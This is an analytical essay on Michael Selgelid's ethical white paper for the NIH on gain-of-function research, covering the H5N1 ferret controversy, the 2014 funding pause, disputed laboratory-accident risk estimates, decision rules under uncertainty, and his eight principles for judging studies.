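# Michael Selgelid's ethical analysis of gain-of-function research for the US National Institutes of Health

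## Why did the NIH commission an ethical analysis, and what was Selgelid asked to do?

In 2015 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funds much of the country's medical research, commissioned the bioethicist Michael Selgelid to analyse the ethics of gain-of-function research. In this debate, gain-of-function (GOF) research means experiments that researchers intend, or can expect, to make a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. In the resulting white paper, *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), he argues that a government cannot decide which studies to fund by weighing risks against benefits alone, and he proposes eight principles that a study can meet to varying degrees.

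Scientists do this work to learn how pathogens infect people and which of them might cause a pandemic, in the hope of improving vaccines, treatments and disease surveillance. Biologists also use the phrase "gain of function" much more broadly, for any change that gives an organism a new or stronger trait. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, or NSABB (2015), the government's official advisory body on the subject, pointed out in a working paper that the great majority of experiments in this broader sense raise no significant safety or security concern.

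GOF research is a kind of dual-use research, which can be used for good or harm. Almost any science fits that description, so policymakers reserve the phrase "dual-use research of concern" for work whose misuse would have exceptionally severe consequences. Selgelid gives three early examples: a genetically engineered mousepox virus in 2001, a poliovirus synthesised from chemical components in 2002, and the 2005 reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Critics of these studies worried mainly about biosecurity, which is protection against theft or deliberate misuse. The GOF debate was equally about biosafety, which is protection against laboratory accidents. Accidents can happen even in well-run laboratories whose staff have good intentions, and analysts can measure past accidents but have no comparable record of terrorists' plans.

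### The ferret experiments and the funding pause

Ron Fouchier's and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's teams started the controversy with experiments on H5N1, a bird flu virus. They produced strains that spread through the air between ferrets, the best animal model for human influenza. The teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could evolve naturally into a strain that spreads between people and causes a pandemic, and their results suggested that it could. The NSABB first recommended that journals publish the findings without the detailed methods. It later approved revised versions in full, and *Nature* and *Science* published them in June 2012. Influenza researchers observed a voluntary moratorium on such work from January 2012 to February 2013, when the US Department of Health and Human Services, the NIH's parent department, issued a framework for deciding which H5N1 studies of this type to fund.

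Concern rose again in the summer of 2014, after mishaps with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in US government laboratories. In *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), the National Research Council's summary of a workshop that December, the biosafety specialist Barbara Johnson describes shipments of pathogens that should have been inactive but were not, and the discovery of viable smallpox in an NIH storage area. She says no US laboratory worker was infected in these incidents, but the White House still urged federal agencies in August to search their facilities for dangerous agents. None of the accidents involved GOF experiments as such, as the NSABB acknowledged, but they made it harder to trust that a laboratory would contain an enhanced influenza virus.

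On 17 October 2014 the Obama administration announced a pause on new funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible between mammals by the respiratory route. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases that coronaviruses cause.) The government also asked scientists already working on such projects, whoever funded them, to stop voluntarily. Researchers could still characterise and test naturally occurring strains, unless they had reason to expect the tests to enhance the virus.

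### The commission

The pause began what the government called a deliberative process. On 22 October 2014, the NSABB was charged with advising on the design of a risk-benefit assessment and then recommending how to evaluate proposed GOF studies. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, held public symposia in December 2014 and March 2016 to involve scientists and other interested people. The NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a private firm, to carry out the risk-benefit assessment and Selgelid to analyze the ethics. The NIH's Office of Science Policy oversaw both contractors and administered the NSABB, so an agency that funds pathogen research ran much of the inquiry into which of that research should be funded. The board's working group discussed a first draft of its advice in January 2016 and produced a revised draft, the NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and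 Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), that May.

The demand for a separate ethical analysis came partly from the first symposium. There the microbiologist David Relman said that even a careful analysis of risks and benefits would leave value judgments to make, as the National Research Council reports. Susan Wolf of the University of Minnesota then asked how the NSABB could bring such judgments into its assessment. According to the NSABB, the meeting's legal and policy discussions prompted the board to look further into ethical questions, and the NIH commissioned Selgelid to help.

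His contract set three tasks:

- review the ethical literature on GOF research;
- analyse existing ethical and decision-making frameworks that might bear on the risks and benefits of GOF studies, on their conduct and on US policy;
- develop a framework that the NSABB could consider when it read the risk-benefit assessment and wrote its recommendations, above all on funding.

The NIH wanted the third task to bring out values that a risk-benefit analysis might miss. It also asked for neutrality and, according to the NSABB, excluded "any definitive recommendations" on whether and how to fund GOF studies, or on the best policy. This is a tight constraint on someone whose job is to propose a way of deciding, and it may help explain why the white paper contains no verdict on any particular experiment, including the ferret studies.

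Selgelid directed two bioethics centres at Monash University in Melbourne, the Centre for Human Bioethics and one that collaborates with the World Health Organization (WHO). According to Monash University, he was one of the main ethicists advising the WHO on the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and he had co-written a report on dual-use research for the Australian prime minister's department. In 2007 he published on the censorship of science, and in 2008 he and Seumas Miller published a book on the dual-use dilemma in biology.

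The white paper went through several versions. In his slides for the board's meeting of 28 September 2015, *Gain of Function Research* (2015), Selgelid listed seven considerations for funding decisions. He had not yet said whether a study must meet them to be acceptable or whether they were matters of degree. He raised the manageability of a study's risks only as a question on a later slide. The working group had been receiving reports from him since November when he delivered a written draft dated 7 December 2015. The NSABB's working paper cited that draft sixteen days later. He also presented the analysis at an NSABB session, *Examination of Ethical Issues Associated with Gain-of-Function Studies*, with two law professors, a bioethicist and a decision science consultant as discussants.

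Two NIH versions of Selgelid's *Gain-of-Function Research* followed in 2016. In the first, from around January, he favors thinking in terms of degrees. The second, a typeset edition from around May, opens with a new executive summary that lists eight principles, now including manageability of risks. Selgelid submitted the paper to *Science and Engineering Ethics* on 25 February 2016, and the journal published it online on 8 August.

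The one large change across these texts is the move from an open question to a settled preference for degrees. The differences between the NIH versions and the journal article are mostly editorial, with one exception. In the January text, Selgelid wrote that the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and his co-authors, prominent critics of the ferret studies, concluded that the risks of making potential pandemic pathogens do not outweigh the benefits. Their view is the reverse, and Selgelid corrected this in the article. He still called Gryphon's assessment "currently underway" there and made no use of its results, though Gryphon's final draft report had been public since December 2015.

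### Refusing money and censoring science

Because the commission concerned funding, Selgelid distinguishes deciding not to fund a study from deciding to censor it. The two are easy to confuse because, under its 2013 policy, the Department of Health and Human Services funds GOF research only if it expects the researchers to publish. If officials judge that a study's results should stay secret, the department should not fund it, but that doesn't mean nobody should do the study. A private funder could pay for it, or another government agency could support it as classified work.

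Selgelid holds that censorship needs stronger justification than a refusal to fund research. Censorship directly interferes with scientific inquiry, academic freedom and free speech. Declining a grant application does not, and the government may simply have a better use for taxpayers' money. He does not claim that censorship is always wrong. In its working paper, the NSABB similarly held that scientific freedom includes freedom from unnecessary interference but not a right to financial support.

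The distinction is valid, but two facts weaken it in practice. The public pays for most life-science research, so many scientists cannot do an experiment if the government refuses to fund it. Many US biosafety requirements are also conditions of federal funding, so a study that loses its grant and proceeds with private money may face less oversight even though it is no less dangerous to the public.

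### Agreement and dispute in the literature

Selgelid relied mainly on database searches for papers that mention both "ethics" and "gain-of-function research". Few of the authors he found were ethicists. This method favours work written after the new label became common, and he left out most of the older dual-use literature, including the debate on censorship. Selgelid and Nicholas Evans, whom he thanks for research assistance, had both already taken part in the debate. Selgelid had questioned the practical value of the ferret studies in a 2013 book chapter, which he cites among the critics. Evans had co-written a 2015 paper with Lipsitch that was critical of experiments creating potential pandemic pathogens. Selgelid does include the defenders' arguments in the review.

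He found that nearly everyone accepted that scientists should keep risks as low as they can, other things being equal. Suggestions included working with milder strains or strains for which a vaccine exists, modifying strains so that they cannot replicate outside the laboratory, and vaccinating staff. He also found a consensus that decisions should be more transparent and involve far more people. Relman had called it unethical to endanger so much of the public without asking anyone except scientists. Most authors also wanted a published risk-benefit analysis, though they disagreed about whether it could be quantitative, and early estimates of the danger of an accident differed greatly.

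Despite general agreement on safety, people disagreed about how much containment the ferret studies needed. Fouchier's team had worked at an enhanced form of biosafety level 3, the second-highest grade of containment, and some critics thought only level 4 was sufficient. Defenders answered that the extra precautions made the work about as safe as it would be at level 4. Others objected that requiring level 4 would raise costs and exclude poorer countries from the research.

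People disagreed more sharply about the benefits. Supporters of publication said the ferret results would help health agencies recognise a dangerous H5N1 strain early in nature and would speed vaccine development. Critics replied that a natural pandemic strain might look quite different from the laboratory ones. Lipsitch and Alison Galvani added in a 2014 paper that international surveillance was too weak to catch such a strain in time. Selgelid himself objected that the swine flu pandemic had shown how little anyone can do to contain a new influenza strain once it emerges, and that manufacturers were unlikely to develop or stockpile a vaccine before the strain existed.

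Lipsitch and Galvani also doubted that the experiments had answered the scientific question. A virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. The effect of a mutation can also depend on the rest of the virus's genes (epistasis), so a change that matters in one strain may do little in another. The microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall argued that if ferrets are a poor guide to humans, the risks of these viruses are as doubtful as the benefits. This is a fair answer to the point about ferrets, but it covers only part of the objection. For the public to benefit, something like the laboratory strain must also arise in nature, someone must detect it, and a health system must be able to act on the warning, none of which is needed for a laboratory accident to do harm.

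Casadevall and Imperiale made a second argument with the philosopher Don Howard. The ferret experiments, they wrote, were the only way to show with certainty that H5N1 had the biological capacity to spread between mammals. Such knowledge often becomes useful late and in ways nobody can foresee, and they thought a risk-benefit analysis should count it. Evans agreed that knowledge has value, but asked whether it is valuable in itself or only for what people can do with it. The answer matters because people's ability to use it depends on vaccine production, health care and political will, which differ greatly between countries. The lawyer Alta Charo inferred that most of the benefits would go to people who are already better off.

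Lipsitch and his co-authors set a stricter test. They asked what additional benefit GOF studies would bring, compared with safer research, to justify the additional risk. The two sides were partly assessing different benefits. Casadevall and Imperiale were considering a fact about H5N1 that they believed no safer method could establish, while Lipsitch and Galvani were considering answers to public health questions, which they thought other research could provide at least as well. Lipsitch and his colleagues based their test on the Nuremberg Code and the Belmont Report, two founding documents on the ethics of research with human subjects. Both require that research benefit society, that no less risky method could secure the same benefit, and that the benefit exceed the risk. Lipsitch and his colleagues therefore judged the creation of potential pandemic pathogens unjustified, unless an objective,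 quantitative risk-benefit analysis showed otherwise.

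## Why does Selgelid think a risk-benefit assessment cannot settle the question?

Like Lipsitch and his colleagues, Selgelid wanted the government to carry out a risk-benefit assessment to inform its decisions, but he doubted that it could determine which studies officials should fund. The probabilities are hard to estimate, and some benefits have not been quantified. Even if scientists knew every relevant fact, people would still disagree about what is valuable, how much the future counts and how much risk is acceptable.

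### Estimating accidents

Selgelid expects both the data and the models behind any risk-benefit assessment to be imperfect. The consequences of a gain-of-function study depend on a vast number of factors, some of which nobody has thought of. They also depend on what terrorists decide to do, which he and the jurist Richard Posner think nobody can predict with any confidence.

Selgelid quotes two estimates of the risk from accidents that differ by a factor of more than three million, even though accidents should be easier to estimate. He found them in Daniel Rozell's letter *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* (2015), which critically reviews the calculations on each side.

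The higher estimate comes from Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby's *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They began with US reports of four infections in no more than 2,044 laboratory-years, or at least 0.2% for each year that a laboratory operates. They multiplied this rate by the chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak, estimated from simple models at 5% to 60%, and got a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. Records from a US government institute's own laboratories, with three infections in 634,500 hours of work, gave a 0.05% to 0.6% chance of a pandemic per full-time worker per year.

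They assumed that the virus would infect 24% to 38% of the world's seven billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. They put the death toll at 2 million to 1.4 billion, and the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. The low end contains an error, which Rozell repeated and Selgelid quoted. A 0.01% chance of 2 million deaths is 200 expected deaths, not 2,000. The inputs give about 17 million deaths, or 1,700 expected deaths, so "2 million" was probably a slip for 20 million. For the high end, the inputs give 1.6 billion deaths rather than 1.4 billion. The expected tolls are therefore roughly right, but the lowest death toll is too small by a factor of about eight.

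Fouchier started from the same infection data and adjusted it for the precautions at his own laboratory. He put the risk of infection below one in 10 million per worker per year. He added that any infected worker would already have been vaccinated and would be quarantined and taking antiviral drugs. By his figures, an accident would cause a pandemic once every 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply one every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years.

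Rozell reports that Lipsitch and Inglesby, replying to Fouchier, doubted that virology laboratories were safer than others and said he had mishandled the absence of recorded influenza infections. A clean record is weak evidence that a risk is tiny. For example, a hundred laboratory-years without an infection rule out only rates above about 3% a year, with 95% confidence. Fouchier also set aside recent accidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because they infected nobody or involved other pathogens or less secure laboratories. His critics counted them because his estimate depends on staff following procedures, and in these accidents staff had failed to follow them.

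Fouchier's number is the harder one to believe. Rozell cites a study that put the chance of an escape going unnoticed at 5% to 15%, and a worker whose infection goes unnoticed would not be quarantined. More broadly, the two sides disagree about which accidents count as evidence, so collecting more reports would not lead them to agree unless they settled that first.

### What the commissioned assessment could measure

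Even a reliable estimate of expected deaths would be hard to use without an estimate of lives saved to compare it with. Selgelid already knew there would be no such estimate, because Gryphon's managing director, Rocco Casagrande, had explained at the NSABB's September 2015 meeting that the data on benefits were too limited to quantify them.

Gryphon Scientific won a $1.1 million contract for the risk-benefit assessment, according to *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, a report by the infectious disease news service CIDRAP. Gryphon's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2016) lists the assessment's four parts as laboratory accidents, deliberate acts against a laboratory, misuse of published information, and benefits.

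Casagrande (2016) explained to the board in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* that, for accidents, Gryphon multiplied the chance of an infection outside containment by the chance that the outbreak escapes local control and by the harm a global outbreak would do. But there was little data on how often accidents happen, so Gryphon mostly compared a modified strain with a natural one and reported how much the modification raised the risk rather than how large the risk was.

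The NSABB's working group explained why relative increases in risk are hard to interpret. A tenfold increase in a minute risk may not matter, while a small increase in a large one may. A twofold difference could reflect only uncertainty in the data. The result also depends on which natural strain is used for comparison. Gryphon compared modified pandemic influenza viruses with the 1918 virus, which is already so dangerous that no modification raised the risk greatly. A milder comparison strain might have made the same experiments look much riskier. Casagrande added that nobody can convert an increase in transmissibility between ferrets into a figure for transmissibility between people in cities.

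Gryphon's work also supported Selgelid's warning about malevolent actors. Gryphon modelled what would happen after an attacker had infected one person or ten, but could not estimate how likely such an attack was. Casagrande instead calculated that the danger from attacks would equal the danger from accidents if someone covertly infected a member of the public once every 50 to 200 years. Officials can at least consider whether attacks are likely to be that common.

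Gryphon identified the benefits that only GOF research could provide. The clearest was helping manufacturers grow seasonal influenza vaccines. Gryphon found few such benefits for pandemic influenza, and it did not estimate how likely any benefit was or how much good it would do. The working group praised the assessment as thorough and objective, but concluded that it allowed "no direct comparison of risk to benefit" for a proposed project.

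This supports Selgelid's doubts about the 2015 risk-benefit assessment, though some of its gaps could be filled. Laboratories could supply the missing accident rates by recording their accidents systematically. Similar data collection would not reveal a terrorist's plans or the value of a discovery that nobody has made yet.

Lipsitch and Inglesby knew most of these difficulties but still wanted numbers. Years of qualitative argument had brought no agreement, they wrote, and without calculations the public had to rely on "unquantified and unverifiable assurances" that particular laboratories were safe. They offered their own figures for others to challenge, and listed reasons they might be too high or too low. They could be too high because, for example, most of this work takes place in laboratories with extra precautions, and a new strain might kill fewer than 1% of the people it infects.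 They could be too low because they covered only US laboratories and counted deaths but no other losses.

They also had an answer to the problem of unpredictable benefits. Funders already judge which research is likely to be most useful when they rank grant applications. Spending the same money on safer influenza research could also produce surprises, so the hope of unforeseen benefits is no reason to prefer the riskier kind. This reply is strong where a safer study would do as well, because officials then don't need to quantify the benefit. It helps less where GOF research offers something unique, since someone must still decide whether that is worth the danger.

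Rozell was more pessimistic than either side. He thought that putting numbers on subjective quantities would only create suspicion, and that an assessment would be most useful if it led researchers to design safer experiments.

### Disagreements that data cannot resolve

Selgelid argues that even if Gryphon had quantified everything, officials would still have to decide which outcomes matter for their own sake. Vaccines, surveillance and economic gains matter mainly because they protect human well-being. It is less clear whether scientific knowledge matters for its own sake, as the dispute between Evans and Casadevall's group had shown. The same is true of security, which Selgelid defines as the "protection of valuable things against loss". No measurement could show whether security is valuable in itself or only a means of protecting well-being, liberty and equality. If it is only a means,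 it makes no sense to accept an overall loss of those things to get more of it, but if it is valuable in itself, such a trade might be reasonable.

A list of ultimate values would not be enough either, because the values can conflict. A study might improve public health overall while exposing people to a serious risk without their consent.

Another problem is that the danger of an accident begins when the laboratory starts work, but the benefits may take decades to arrive. Economists often discount future benefits. At a rate of 3% a year, 100 lives saved in 30 years count for about as much as 41 saved today, while at zero they count in full. Selgelid asks whether there should be a discount rate and what it should be, but does not propose an answer.

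Selgelid gives most attention to attitudes to risk. Many people mind a loss more than they would welcome a gain of the same size, and he does not think this obviously irrational. Two officials with the same values could therefore accept the same assessment and still disagree about a study that would probably save many lives but has a very small chance of causing a catastrophe.

### The H5N1 calculation

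Selgelid illustrates this with a hypothetical choice about a GOF study of H5N1. Without the study, there is a 10% chance that the virus evolves naturally into a pandemic strain and kills 100 million people. The study may lead to better control measures, which would reduce the toll to 40 million. It may also cause a pandemic through an accident or an attack, possibly with a strain worse than any that would have arisen in nature.

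The standard method is to compare the options by expected utility, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Selgelid measures value by deaths alone.

| Outcome if the study goes ahead | Probability | Deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic, no better controls | 5% | 100 million | 5,000,000 |
| Natural pandemic, better controls | 5% | 40 million | 2,000,000 |
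| Accident or attack, natural-type strain, no better controls | 0.6% | 100 million | 600,000 |
| Accident or attack, natural-type strain, better controls | 0.4% | 40 million | 160,000 |
| Accident or attack, worse strain, no better controls | 0.06% | 2.5 billion | 1,500,000 |
| Accident or attack, worse strain, better controls | 0.04% | 1 billion | 400,000 |
| No pandemic | 88.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 9,660,000 |

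Without the study, the expected death toll is 10% of 100 million, or 10 million. The study would prevent an expected 3 million deaths from natural pandemics and cause an expected 2.66 million through accidents and attacks. By the standard of expected utility, the government should fund it, because it would save a net 340,000 expected lives.

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, gives the opposite answer. The worst possible outcome is 100 million deaths without the study and 2.5 billion with it. Both rules use the same facts, so a better assessment would not remove the conflict.

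Small changes to the figures can reverse the case for funding the study. If the chance of the outcome with 2.5 billion deaths rises from 0.06% to about 0.074%, and the chance of no pandemic falls to match, the study's expected toll passes 10 million deaths and the assessment no longer supports funding. That is a change of less than a quarter in one very small probability, while experts' estimates of accident risk differed by a factor of millions. The result is almost as sensitive to the estimated benefits. Selgelid gives the study an even chance of producing better controls before a natural pandemic. If that chance were below about 44%, the study would again be expected to cause more deaths than it prevented.

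### Choosing a decision rule

Selgelid's main objection to expected utility is that it can recommend reckless gambles. Suppose someone rolls a die once, losing $100,000 on a six and winning $20,001 on any other number. On average the gamble gains 83 cents, but almost anyone who isn't rich would refuse it because of the one in six chance of losing the equivalent of their house. He suggests that it may likewise be reasonable to forgo the expected gain of 340,000 lives to avoid any real chance of 2.5 billion deaths. Rozell similarly considers a 0.1% chance of 999 deaths ethically different from a 99.9% chance of one death, although the expected toll is the same.

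The die example is weaker than it looks, because expected utility concerns how good or bad outcomes are, and money measures that only roughly. For most people, losing a house is far more than five times as bad as winning $20,001 is good, so a defender of expected utility can refuse the gamble too. They could also say that the death of 2.5 billion people is more than 25 times as bad as the death of 100 million, because societies might not recover. In the H5N1 case, counting the worst outcome as 23% worse than its death toll alone implies reverses the verdict. But someone must still judge how bad such a catastrophe would be, so the disagreement shifts from risk to values.

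He also considers the method impractical here, because officials would have to list every possible outcome with its probability and value, which they can't do for malevolent use.

Maximin avoids reckless gambles, but Selgelid thinks it is too cautious. He imagines a study that would very probably bring enormous benefits. Its worst possible outcome is extremely unlikely and only slightly worse than the worst that could happen without the study. Maximin would still rule the study out, because it ignores the benefits lost, the probabilities, and how much worse the worst case is.

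The opposite rule, maximax, is to choose the option with the best possible outcome. Selgelid compares it to buying a lottery ticket, and thinks it may be the reasoning behind some speculative research. A study with a slightly worse expected result might be worth funding if it had some chance of leading to a vaccine against all influenza strains. The rule is plainly foolish in other cases, and it doesn't help us choose in the H5N1 example, because the best outcome is no pandemic whether or not the study is done.

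He therefore keeps all three as goals rather than rules. Other things being equal, an option is better if it has the highest expected utility, the least bad worst case or the best possible outcome. When these goals conflict, he suggests giving more weight to the worst case if the stakes are high, to the best case if they are low, and to expected utility if the stakes are low or the gamble can be repeated. He does not assign numbers to these weights, and he thinks a democracy should follow its citizens' attitudes to risk.

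When studies carry a catastrophic risk, funding more of them over many years makes at least one disaster more likely, even if the government hopes that good and bad results will average out. Rozell reports a calculation by Lynn Klotz and Edward Sylvester, who assumed that each laboratory had a 0.3% chance of an escape per year. For 42 laboratories, they calculated an 80% chance of at least one escape in 13 years.

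### Precaution

The precautionary principle has several versions, and the mildest does not rule out risky research. Under that version, which comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Selgelid accepts that uncertainty about accidents or misuse is no reason to ignore those risks.

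The strongest version of the precautionary principle forbids any action that might cause serious harm. Selgelid adopts the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's objection that inaction may also cause serious harm. A gain-of-function study might start a pandemic, but without the study the world might fail to control one, so the principle forbids both choices.

Sunstein's version of the precautionary principle applies only to catastrophes whose likelihood passes some threshold. Selgelid replies that people with different attitudes to risk will set different thresholds. He also argues, following the philosopher Steve Clarke, that doing a study and refraining from it may both still pass the threshold. His H5N1 figures illustrate both points. If the principle covers any 1% chance of 50 million deaths, it forbids both the study and refraining from it, but if it covers only a 0.05% chance of a billion deaths,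 it forbids just the study.

Other authors had proposed milder principles for dual-use research that require scientists to take reasonable precautions against credible threats. Clarke questioned what these principles add, since an ordinary cost-benefit analysis already includes credible threats. A principle that replaced the analysis would ignore the benefits lost by taking precautions.

### Rights and earlier ethical frameworks

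None of these rules takes account of who bears the risk. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that everyone has a provisional right not to be exposed to risk. The right can't be absolute, because it would then forbid driving a car, which exposes strangers to some danger. Hansson allows others to override it only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits each person exposed.

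Selgelid thinks Hansson's condition for overriding the right is too strict. Scientific research as a whole may benefit nearly everyone enormously, but it doesn't benefit everyone equally, and some people may bear its risks and gain little. On a strict reading, Hansson's condition would therefore rule out scientific research as a whole. Selgelid proposes instead that overriding the right is acceptable "to the degree that" the system is fair and works to the advantage of those exposed. This is more realistic, but it gives up much of the protection a right is meant to provide. The people who most need that protection are those who bear the risk and gain nothing, and under Selgelid's version large gains to everyone else can outweigh their complaint.

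He also considers the doctrine of double effect, which permits some acts with a harmful side effect. The act must not be wrong in itself, the person must intend only the good effect and not use the harm to achieve it, and the good must outweigh the harm. The standard example is a driver who swerves away from a crowd and kills one pedestrian. The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke compared this driver with scientists who foresee that someone might misuse their work. The cases differ because the driver is almost certain to cause the death directly, while misuse is only a possibility and someone else would commit it. Selgelid leaves open whether the doctrine is sound, but he takes from Uniacke the view that scientists and funders share responsibility for harms they foresee and make possible, and so should keep the risks low.

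Selgelid draws on the Belmont Report's three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Lipsitch had already applied the report's requirements about risks and benefits to GOF research. Selgelid points out that its requirement of informed consent is harder to apply, because a pandemic could reach anyone and nobody can ask everyone's permission. He suggests that community consent or democratic decisions might replace it. He also takes from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's framework for medical ethics the idea that principles can conflict and that people must then balance them.

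Selgelid's closest model is the ethics of quarantine. Public health frameworks require, among other things, a serious threat, evidence that a restriction will work, the least restrictive effective measure, fair treatment and compensation. Selgelid argues that exposing people to risk without their consent resembles restricting their liberty, so similar principles should apply. The comparison is imperfect because officials know whom they have quarantined and can hear their appeals or compensate them, which they could hardly do for the victims of a pandemic.

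Writers on public health usually hold that a measure must meet all of these requirements. Selgelid borrows much of their content but doubts that they can serve as necessary conditions, because it is often unclear whether a measure has met one. For example, a measure may require evidence of effectiveness, with no standard for how much is enough.

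## What are the eight principles, and can they guide a decision?

Selgelid proposes that officials consider how well a study satisfies each of his eight principles, then judge how acceptable it would be to fund, conduct or publish it. The study does not have to reach a pass mark, and he gives no formula for combining the principles.

| Principle | A study is more acceptable if |
|---|---|
| Research imperative | it addresses a more important public health question |
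| Proportionality | officials have better reason to expect that it will answer the question and that its benefits will outweigh its risks |
| Minimisation of risks | officials can be more confident that no safer research would do as much good, and the researchers have taken reasonable precautions |
| Manageability of risks | the world could better control the consequences of an accident or misuse |
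| Justice | its risks and benefits fall more evenly, and anyone it harms receives compensation |
| Good governance (democracy) | the decision better reflects citizens' values and attitudes to risk |
| Evidence | officials know more about the risks, the benefits, who gains or loses, and what the public values |
| International outlook and engagement | other countries accept it more widely, and the funding country has consulted them |

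The principles on importance, proportionality, minimisation and manageability overlap heavily with a risk-benefit assessment. The riskier a study is, the more important its question has to be. In a footnote, Selgelid adds that importance depends on how much public health needs the answer. If better disease surveillance would protect people just as well, the question matters less.

The minimisation principle resembles the public health rule that officials should use the least restrictive of equally effective measures. It does not require them to prefer a safer study that would do less good, or specify how much a laboratory should spend on a small reduction in risk.

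How manageable a risk is depends partly on conditions outside the laboratory, so the same experiment could become more acceptable as global control measures improve. Selgelid thinks a study with a serious and unmanageable risk might still be worth doing if it addressed an even worse risk. He says some people might think this of the ferret experiments, but he doesn't say whether he agrees.

These four principles overlap because a study's expected benefit affects its importance, its proportionality, and how much unmanageable risk officials should accept. An official who scored each principle separately and added the scores could count the same benefit three times. To apply proportionality, officials must also judge whether the benefits are likely to outweigh the risks, and Selgelid said an assessment could not settle that for them. The principles may help them organise that judgment.

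### Fairness and compensation

The justice principle concerns who bears the risks and who benefits, which a total of expected deaths doesn't show. Selgelid thinks it arguably unjust if the risks fall most heavily on people in countries with weak health systems, or on people who are unlikely to benefit. It would also be unjust if people were harmed and nobody compensated them. Wealthy countries that fund this research should therefore protect the most vulnerable, make the benefits widely available and compensate victims, both at home and abroad. A funder could make a study more acceptable without changing the experiment, for example by promising to share any vaccine that results.

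He does not say who would pay compensation, how much, or how victims would prove that a virus came from a laboratory. At the January 2016 session where he presented the framework, Alta Charo discussed strict liability, according to the NSABB (2016). This legal rule makes whoever causes harm pay for it even if they were not careless, which gives them a reason to consider costs that would otherwise fall on others. She also suggested special funds for the most vulnerable people.

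Compensation on this scale would be difficult. If a laboratory caused a pandemic that killed 17 million people, the low end of what Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply, and had to pay $100,000 per death, it would owe $1.7 trillion, which no laboratory could pay. The government could instead charge each laboratory in advance for the deaths it should expect to cause. The charge would be $170 million a year at Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest probability, 0.01% a year, and about $50 a year at Fouchier's rate of one pandemic every 33 billion years. The two sides would therefore have to settle their dispute about accidents before the government could set the charge.

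Charo also argued that decision makers should take extra care when a decision affects people who have no say in it. This goes further than Selgelid's justice principle, which concerns how evenly the risks and benefits are distributed.

### Public deliberation in place of consent

Selgelid suggests that communities could consent through deliberative democracy, in place of individual consent. Citizens would discuss a question before officials settle it, and officials would learn what people value and how much risk they will accept. He also thinks decisions made this way are necessary for public trust, which the government could lose even without an accident.

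Selgelid's model is the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, an NIH body that held public reviews of especially difficult gene transfer studies in human subjects. He suggests that the NSABB could play a similar role for GOF research. Imperiale and Casadevall had proposed a national board on the same model, with access to national security information. But Selgelid is unsure about reviewing individual GOF experiments in public, which could spread dangerous information or encourage other laboratories to do similar work. The public might therefore debate the general policy without learning exactly what risk it was accepting.

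Community consent is also weaker than individual consent. A patient can refuse to join a trial, but someone on the losing side of a public deliberation faces the same risk as everyone else. Americans also can't consent for people in other countries. The international principle partly addresses this by making a study's acceptability depend on whether people abroad accept it. Selgelid does not say whether he means foreign governments or their citizens, or what should happen if Americans approve of a study and other countries object.

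David Fidler, a law professor at Indiana University, told the January session that both the white paper and the NSABB working group's draft report treated the global issues superficially. According to the NSABB, he complained that neither used the findings of earlier assessments by bodies such as the WHO. He wanted the white paper to cover in more detail which international efforts had worked, which had failed and which mechanisms the United States might support. The criticism is fair, because even in the journal version, Selgelid's discussion of the principle consists of a brief argument for consultation and a quotation from a 2010 report by a presidential bioethics commission.

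The evidence principle calls for more risk-benefit research, continued monitoring of accidents and safety compliance, and sometimes access to secret intelligence about malevolent groups. It also calls for social research into the values people hold on reflection. A better-informed decision is more acceptable whether officials fund the study or reject it. Like the democracy principle, this one mostly concerns how the government decides. Two proposals that reached the same agency in the same month would probably satisfy the democracy principle about equally, so it would rarely help officials choose between them.

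### Why degrees rather than requirements?

Selgelid does not make each principle a necessary condition, partly because he doubts that clear thresholds exist. If the research imperative were a necessary condition, for example, an extraordinarily risky study would have to address an important public health question, and officials would have to decide exactly how much risk is extraordinary and how much importance is enough. He also doubts that there is a clear threshold for how confident officials must be that a study meets a requirement. Finally, he thinks strict requirements might rule out too much research, because great strength on one principle can sometimes make up for weakness on another.

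Recent US policy supports his point about vagueness. NIH notices that followed a May 2025 executive order require grant holders to identify and report certain research that "could cause significant societal consequences". *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research* points out that institutional biosafety committees already knew the types of experiment on the government's list, but this criterion was new to them.

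Still, a line can be useful even if its exact position is arbitrary. At the January 2016 meeting, Relman proposed that nobody should try to create a highly transmissible and highly virulent pathogen that does not exist in nature. He admitted that regulators would have to define "highly" and allow for exceptions, which is much the same difficulty Selgelid describes. But according to the NSABB, he thought a stated norm would alert scientists who had not considered the possible consequences of their work. A spectrum from better to worse would not warn them in this way. Funding is also a yes-or-no decision, so officials will draw a line somewhere. If they never say where, applicants cannot plan for it and the public cannot check whether officials apply it consistently.

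Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson (2015), in *The ethics of biosafety considerations in gain-of-function research*, argue that some rules for research on human subjects should also apply to experiments that endanger the public, even those without human subjects. Research ethics had mostly ignored accidental laboratory infections, treating them as a problem of occupational health. That approach makes little sense for a virus that could spread around the world. They treat two Nuremberg Code requirements as necessary conditions for any study, whatever its other merits: its benefits must exceed its risks, and no safer method can provide those benefits.

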